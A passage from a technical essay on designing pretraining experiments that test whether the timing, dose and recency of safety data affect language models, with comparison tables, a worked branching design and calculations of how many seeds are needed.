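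Probes might tell late aliases from early ones because recently learned names produce larger activations or more confident answers. To control for this, the researchers selected subsets in which early and late aliases had the same joint distribution of six activation statistics, including size. Separately, they matched seven measures of the model's immediate output, such as its entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens). At most token positions, probes trained on the matched subsets did about as well as probes trained on random subsets of the same size. At one position, the average activation size was identical for early and late aliases, yet the probe was right about 70% of the time.

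They also matched examples on the model's loss on the prompt and on how varied its sampled continuations were. Matching the continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so the model's confidence may explain a small part of the signal. When matching on activation statistics, coarse ranges allow some differences to remain, but fine ranges leave too little data to train a good probe. At the last token, dividing each statistic into 5 ranges left 3,958 examples, while dividing it into 65 left 14.

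The researchers trained the finished model again on one of the earlier datasets to find out what the trace records. The average activation for that dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the trace doesn't simply record when the model first learned something. Tripling the number of passes in a stage also moved its dataset closer to that end. Position on the line therefore depends on how much the model trained on a dataset as well as how recently, and a heavily trained old dataset could look newer than it is.

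The most relevant test for path dependence gave all six datasets the same recency by following the sequential stages with 30 epochs of training on all the data shuffled together. The probe's accuracy in telling the first dataset from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the drop came in the first few epochs, and accuracy then stayed nearly level. When the researchers mixed the data from the start, the probe did no better than chance, so the remaining signal must come from the earlier order.

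This is path dependence in the model's internal state, with total data, learning rate and final recency all matched, but it isn't evidence of path dependence in behaviour. The researchers could fine-tune a model to report the training stage of new aliases with about 80% accuracy, so it can use the information when trained to do so. They don't claim that models use it otherwise. They suggest that the trace survives because nothing pushes gradient descent to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task. If so, the trace may last because it makes little difference to the model's answers.

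Models can have different internal histories and still produce similar outputs. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models with different random seeds and different shuffles of the same text, and found that their predictions grew more alike over the later part of training. Random shuffles are a mild test of order effects, because no kind of text comes consistently early or late. A stronger test would be to train models on conflicting safety data in opposite orders, give them all the same long mixed stage, and compare how they act.

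## Which designs equalise which factors

Training models on conflicting safety data in opposite orders, then giving them all the same mixed stage, would match the arms more closely than most existing experiments do. Whichever data came first would still have the longer lag. A longer mixed stage makes that difference matter less but can't remove it, because it adds the same amount to both lags.

### Position, exposure and lag add up to the whole run

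Let p be the number of tokens before the safety data begins, e the number of tokens the model trains on while that data is in the mixture, k the lag, and T the total length of the run. Then

p + e + k = T

The exposure length is the dose D divided by the density d, so

p + D/d + k = T

Two arms with different positions must therefore differ in at least one other term. If dose and density are equal, a later position means a shorter lag when total length is also equal, or a longer run when the lag is equal. Start-and-continue designs fix the total length and set the lag to zero, so the dose or the density must differ.

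Training more models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the effect of a safety block on some test score is linear:

effect = a·p + b·k + c·T + constant

Here a is the extra effect of the block on a model that was more mature at exposure, b is the change in the effect as the lag grows (normally a loss), and c is the extra effect that shows up when the tested model has trained for longer. With dose and density fixed, T is just p + k plus a constant, so

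effect = (a + c)·p + (b + c)·k + constant

Even with a model trained for every combination of position and lag, a researcher could estimate only a + c and b + c, not a, b and c separately. Demographers have the same trouble separating the effects of age, year of birth and calendar year. Bends and jumps are easier to attribute than steady trends. For example, if the effect dropped sharply at the same lag for every position, forgetting would be the obvious cause. To explain a steady trend, the researcher has to bring in an assumption from outside the experiment, such as that maturity at the time of testing makes no difference.

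### What the existing experiments matched

The next table compares the main designs. Position has no column because it differs between the arms in every row. The first row includes the comparison of four start times by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*

| Design | Dose equal? | Density equal? | Learning rate equal? | Lag equal? | Total length equal? | What a difference can show |
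|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different start times, then continue to the end (Korbak and colleagues; Sam and colleagues) | No | Yes | Depends on the schedule | Only for the last tokens | Yes | Whether an earlier start helps, together with the extra data it brings |
| Documents throughout or only in midtraining (Tice and colleagues) | No | Yes | Roughly | Only for the last tokens | Yes | The same |
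| Midtraining or continued pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, on average | No | Nearly | Whether a dense stage at the end beats a thinner, longer one |
| Corpus sorted in opposite orders (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Only at a constant rate | No | Yes | Whether order matters, recency included |
| Fixed maths budget, diluted or saved for the end (*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*) | Yes | No | Only at a constant rate | No | Yes | Which placement suits a given schedule |
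| One block at ten positions (Bergsma and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Only within flat stretches | No | Yes | Which position works best under a given schedule |
| Facts inserted at three checkpoints (Chang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Only in the constant-rate check | Yes | No | Whether more mature models learn or forget differently |
| Blurred images, then a fixed recovery (Achille and colleagues) | No | Yes | Only at a constant rate | Yes | No | Whether a long early deficit does lasting harm |
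| Six datasets in sequence, then mixed (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the last exposure | Yes | Whether order leaves an internal trace |

An unequal factor weakens a conclusion only if it could have produced the result. If early data works better despite a longer lag, the unequal lag makes the result more convincing. So a researcher with limited money should first equalise the factors that favour the order they expect to work better. To show that early safety data lasts, they should start with the dose and the learning rate, because both usually favour an early start.

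### Remedies and their costs

The learning rate is the easiest factor to equalise. Researchers can insert the safety data only in the stable phase of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, then give every arm the same cooldown on neutral text. This design can't test data placed in the cooldown, where many developers put their best data.

A shared cooldown can also affect some later tests. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes the better fine-tuning results of models without a cooldown to flatter minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss less. A cooldown might therefore change how much of a safety effect remains after post-training, even if it affects all the arms equally before then. Fine-tuning each model from both its last checkpoint before the cooldown and its final one would test this with little extra compute. Averaging late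 checkpoints avoids the cooldown, but it also reduces the influence of the last data.

Mirrored orders (A then B, and B then A) at a constant learning rate equalise dose, density, learning rate and total length. Comparing them shows whether order makes any difference but not why, because the lag after A is zero when A comes last and the full length of B when A comes first.

Adding a shared block of later training, C, makes the two lags more alike in relative terms. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the gain from training on a fact fell by about a quarter of its original size each time the lag grew tenfold. Suppose that safety data fades in the same way and that A and B are 10 billion tokens each. If C is also 10 billion tokens, A has a lag of 20 billion in one order and 10 billion in the other, and recency alone would produce a gap of about 7.5% of the original gain. If C is 90 billion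 tokens, the lags are 100 and 90 billion, and the expected gap is only about 1%. A larger gap would then need another explanation. This design requires extra training, which may also erase a real effect before anyone measures it.

Testing several doses at each position addresses the dose problem more directly than equalising the dose, because it shows how quickly extra data stops helping. The researcher can then express the effect of position as an equivalent dose, as Kotha and Liang do for replay. Fitting a curve requires at least three doses per position, and the comparison should stay within the range tested. The method also assumes that more data always has a larger effect, which may not hold for safety data. A larger dose at the same density takes longer to deliver, so it changes the lag or the length of the run.

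Moving-average weights combine learning rate and lag in one number, so they offer a way to match both at once. With weight decay λ, the share of the newest update at step t is η_tλ. Suppose a schedule sets this share to 1/(t + s), where s is a constant that keeps the early steps from being too large. Later steps shrink update i by the product of (1 − 1/(j + s)) over every step j from i + 1 to T, which simplifies to (i + s)/(T + s). The final weight of update i is therefore

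c_i = 1/(i + s) × (i + s)/(T + s) = 1/(T + s)

Every update ends with the same weight because the learning rate falls just fast enough to offset the fading of older updates. If s is small, the learning rate a fifth of the way through the run is almost five times the rate at the end. The learning rate and the fading cancel in the formula, but each still differs between the arms. Updates with equal weight don't necessarily have equal influence either, since Bergsma and colleagues found that old updates become less useful as the rest of the model changes.

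Crossing the order of the data with the learning-rate schedule shows how far the schedule is responsible for a result. With two orders and two schedules, the quantity of interest is

(early − late at a constant rate) − (early − late under decay)

If the early-late gap differs greatly between the two schedules, the effect of order depends on the schedule, as it did when the ranking of the maths placements reversed. If the gap is nearly the same and early placement gives better results under both schedules, the learning rate is an unlikely cause. But the difference between the gaps combines four noisy results instead of two. Measuring it as precisely as a single gap takes four times as many runs, because there are twice as many arms and each needs twice as many runs. Changing the schedule also doesn't separate position from lag.

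### A worked design with 1 billion safety tokens

The following hypothetical design combines a stable-phase insertion, a shared cooldown and two different lags. A main run trains on shuffled web text at a constant learning rate. Three branches each replace a block of 1 billion tokens of that text with safety tokens, starting after 20, 60 or 89 billion tokens. Each branch then rejoins the main run's sequence of text until 90 billion tokens, and all three finish with the same neutral cooldown from 90 to 100 billion tokens.

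These arms have the same total length but different lags. So the researcher also copies the first two models right after the safety block and puts the copies through the same cooldown, on the same text. The copies finish at 31 and 71 billion tokens.

The table adds two calculated columns. The first converts each lag into tokens at the peak learning rate, assuming a linear cooldown to zero. The second gives the block's share of the final weights in the moving average, assuming old updates fade over a timescale of 10 billion tokens at the peak rate.

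| Block starts at | Model tested at | Lag | Lag in peak-rate tokens | Block's moving-average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 100 billion | 79 billion | 74 billion | 0.006% |
| 60 billion | 100 billion | 39 billion | 34 billion | 0.3% |
| 89 billion | 100 billion | 10 billion | 5 billion | 5.8% |
| 20 billion | 31 billion | 10 billion | 5 billion | 5.8% |
| 60 billion | 71 billion | 10 billion | 5 billion | 5.8% |

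The last three arms have the same dose, density, lag and moving-average weight, and the same learning rate during and after exposure. They differ in position and total length. Matching the weights among the 100-billion-token arms by raising the dose would be impractical. To match the last block's weight, a block starting at 60 billion tokens would have to be about 11 billion tokens long, and one starting at 20 billion about 47 billion.

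Each endpoint also needs a neutral control of the same length, trained on web text throughout and given the same cooldown. Comparing each endpoint with its control removes the general improvement between 31 and 100 billion tokens, but a more capable model may still show the effect of its safety data more clearly. If the test is multiple-choice, a model trained on 31 billion tokens may not be able to answer in that format. Tice and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in midtraining for this reason, and this design could include them in the shared cooldown.

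Because the arms branch from one main run, training the five treated models and three controls takes 271 billion tokens, compared with 604 billion for eight separate runs.

### How to read the results

| Pattern of effects | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Equal after a 10-billion-token lag, smaller after 39 billion, smallest after 79 billion | Recency |
| Larger for later blocks at equal lag, but hardly changed by a longer lag | Maturity at exposure |
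| At 100 billion tokens, the earliest block has a larger effect than the latest, and the gap persists through more shared training | Lasting path dependence |
| Smaller after long lags, but still well above zero | Ambiguous: a lasting effect or slow forgetting |
| Larger after a long lag than after a short one at the same position | Ambiguous: later learning built on the block, or a more capable model shows its effect better |
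| No effect in any arm | Ambiguous: too few safety tokens or too blunt a test |

Even the clearer patterns depend on assumptions. In the recency pattern, the models tested after longer lags had also trained for longer, so the effect could have shrunk because mature models show it less, though ordinary forgetting seems more likely. The maturity pattern would also appear if models showed the effect more clearly after more training and forgetting cancelled this increase in the long-lag arms. The linear formula allows the two to cancel at both 20 and 60 billion tokens, but that would be a strange coincidence.

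Slow forgetting is the hardest alternative to rule out. If the safety data faded like Chang and colleagues' facts, increasing the lag from 10 billion to 39 billion tokens would erase about 15% of the original gain, and increasing it to 79 billion would erase about 22%. Those two results would look much like a plateau. Confirming the third pattern therefore requires more training after 100 billion tokens, preferably on a mixture that includes some safety text, so that every model has equally recent exposure to it. If the early block's advantage remains after that training, recency and dose can't explain it.

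The fixed cooldown also has a drawback, because it takes up 32% of the shortest run but only 10% of the longest. Researchers often scale the cooldown to the run, as in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which describes cooldowns of about 20% of the steps before them. Under that rule, the cooldowns here would last about 4, 12 and 18 billion tokens, so the lags would no longer be equal.

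Testing the models after fine-tuning adds another complication. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning causes more forgetting the longer a model has been pretrained. The same fine-tuning could therefore erase more from the 100-billion-token model with the latest block than from the 31-billion-token model, even though both had a lag of 10 billion tokens before fine-tuning.

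### Should every arm use the same settings?

Matching settings can itself be unfair. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, shuffled and sorted data had very different best final learning rates, so any shared rate puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. In *Straight to Zero*, the best peak rate for WSD was lower in longer runs, so a single peak rate may not suit both the shortest and the longest arm of the worked design.

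Whether to equalise settings across orders or tune them for each order depends on the question. A developer who can choose both the order and the schedule wants the combination that gives the best model, and should compare each order at its own best settings. A researcher studying path dependence wants to know whether order matters when nothing else changes, and tuning each order separately would bring back the difference in learning rate that the design was supposed to remove.

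Tuning can also produce a winner by luck. If five settings are equally good, random variation alone will put the best of the five results about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical run, on average, so an arm with five attempts would tend to beat an arm with one. Each arm needs the same number of attempts, and the researcher should retrain the winning settings with new random seeds before comparing them. Tuning only for a safety score could also select a model that is safe because it is worse at everything.

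The most informative approach is to run every order at every setting in a small grid and publish all the results. If introducing the data early works better at every shared setting, and also when each order uses its own best setting, little is left to dispute. If the ranking changes across the grid, a claim about order has to include the settings it applies to.

### Developers choose whole stages

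A more practical objection is that developers choose between whole packages, such as adding documents to midtraining or running a short extra stage afterwards, rather than choosing a lag or a density in isolation. Each package has its own learning-rate restart, replay and position. Tice and colleagues compared such packages, and their result is directly useful to a developer with a similar model and similar post-training, whichever factors caused it.

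This is a good reason to run whole-stage comparisons, but the separate factors still matter because a package can stop working when one part changes. For example, ten times as much post-training may erase the advantage of a dense final stage if that advantage comes from recency, but it may survive if it comes from density. A developer planning much heavier reinforcement learning needs to know which explanation is true, and a comparison of packages can't show that.

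Whole-stage comparisons still need a control that goes through the same stage without the safety documents, which costs little when the stage is short.

### Random variation between runs

Matching the arms helps little if two identical runs would differ by as much as the arms do. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) gives the basic rule that one pretraining dataset counts as better than another only if the gain exceeds the variation between random seeds. That variation is hard to estimate when each run is expensive.

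*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated runs. It adds nine new language model training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The random seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters and with sudden spikes in loss.

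Individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. On a two-option test where each model picks both options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 75% of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same misalignment rate but choose the misaligned action in quite different situations. Scores on gender-bias tests also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias, but a new safety test could be unreliable too.

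Tice and colleagues defend training one model per arm by citing this work and a study that found even stronger regularities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' predictions followed the overall frequency of words, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. The same phases appeared across three architectures, two training datasets and different seeds. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

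This is good evidence that ordinary language learning follows a regular course, but we can infer little from it about safety behaviour. The test measured the probability of single words in ordinary sentences, and the researchers had filtered out sentences likely to be toxic. Whether a model accepts or resists shutdown could vary a great deal without visibly changing the test's average.

Results from some of the same models are less reassuring. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the full probability distributions differed between models trained with different seeds. The models became more similar very early in training, then diverged sharply as they learned to use context. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. On rare words,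 the models ended further apart than they began. The trend with size is encouraging for larger models, but the largest one tested had only 410 million parameters.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints of one run, which takes less compute than repeating the run. This is useful for spotting an unstable test, but it could badly understate the variation between seeds in a comparison that includes a cooldown. Once the learning rate is close to zero, consecutive checkpoints are nearly identical, even if another seed would have given a very different score.

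Error bars from a single finished model don't include the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between identical fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large as the usual sampling error.

### How many repeated runs a small effect needs

If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true gap between two arms, the number of runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level is about

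n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

The last column of the next table applies to the difference between two effects with separate controls, as in the worked design. It assumes that the four results vary independently.

| True gap | Runs per arm, two arms | Runs per arm, two arms and two controls |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 2 | 4 |
| 2σ | 4 | 8 |
| 1σ | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5σ | 63 | 126 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. Estimating σ from the same few runs requires up to two more runs per arm. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives seed counts that match the formula, ranging from 1 to 94 depending on the measure, and describes 94 as "more than anyone will train". The paper warns that its counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude because it estimated σ from six runs.

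With only one run per arm, a gap has to exceed about 2.8σ before it can be distinguished from seed variation. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same threshold for its overall comparisons, but it estimates σ by pooling results from repeated runs of five tokenizers. Stage-order researchers could repeat a few arms and apply the pooled estimate to all of them, if the arms seem about equally variable.

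For the alignment documents, suppose that misalignment rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation (σ) of 3 points. This is a guess, twice the 1.5-point standard error that Tice and colleagues report for the aligned throughout arm. The 9-point gap between the midtraining and continued-pretraining arms after post-training would then be 3σ. Confirming it would take about two runs of each arm, or up to four if σ also has to be estimated from those runs. Confirming the 2-point gap between the throughout and continued-pretraining arms would take 36 runs of each. At 20,000 GPU-hours per full run, the throughout arm alone would need 720,000 GPU-hours.

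Factorial designs need fewer runs because they use each run in several comparisons. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models in 16 combinations of design choices, with at least two seeds for each. The standard deviation of the loss between identical runs was 0.0036, but the standard error of each effect was only about 0.0013 because each effect is an average over all the combinations. An earlier estimate with only one seed had inferred the noise from the spread of the effects and put the standard error at 0.0102, nearly eight times as high.

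The worked design gets some of the same benefit from its shared main run. An arm and its control are identical until the safety block begins, so the difference between them may vary less than the difference between two unrelated runs. But every repetition needs a new main run, because branches from a single one can't show whether the result holds for other seeds. Eight repetitions would take about 2.2 trillion tokens, roughly four times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' base-model runs. By the cautious figures in the table, eight repetitions would be enough to detect a gap of two standard deviations between the effects of early and late blocks.
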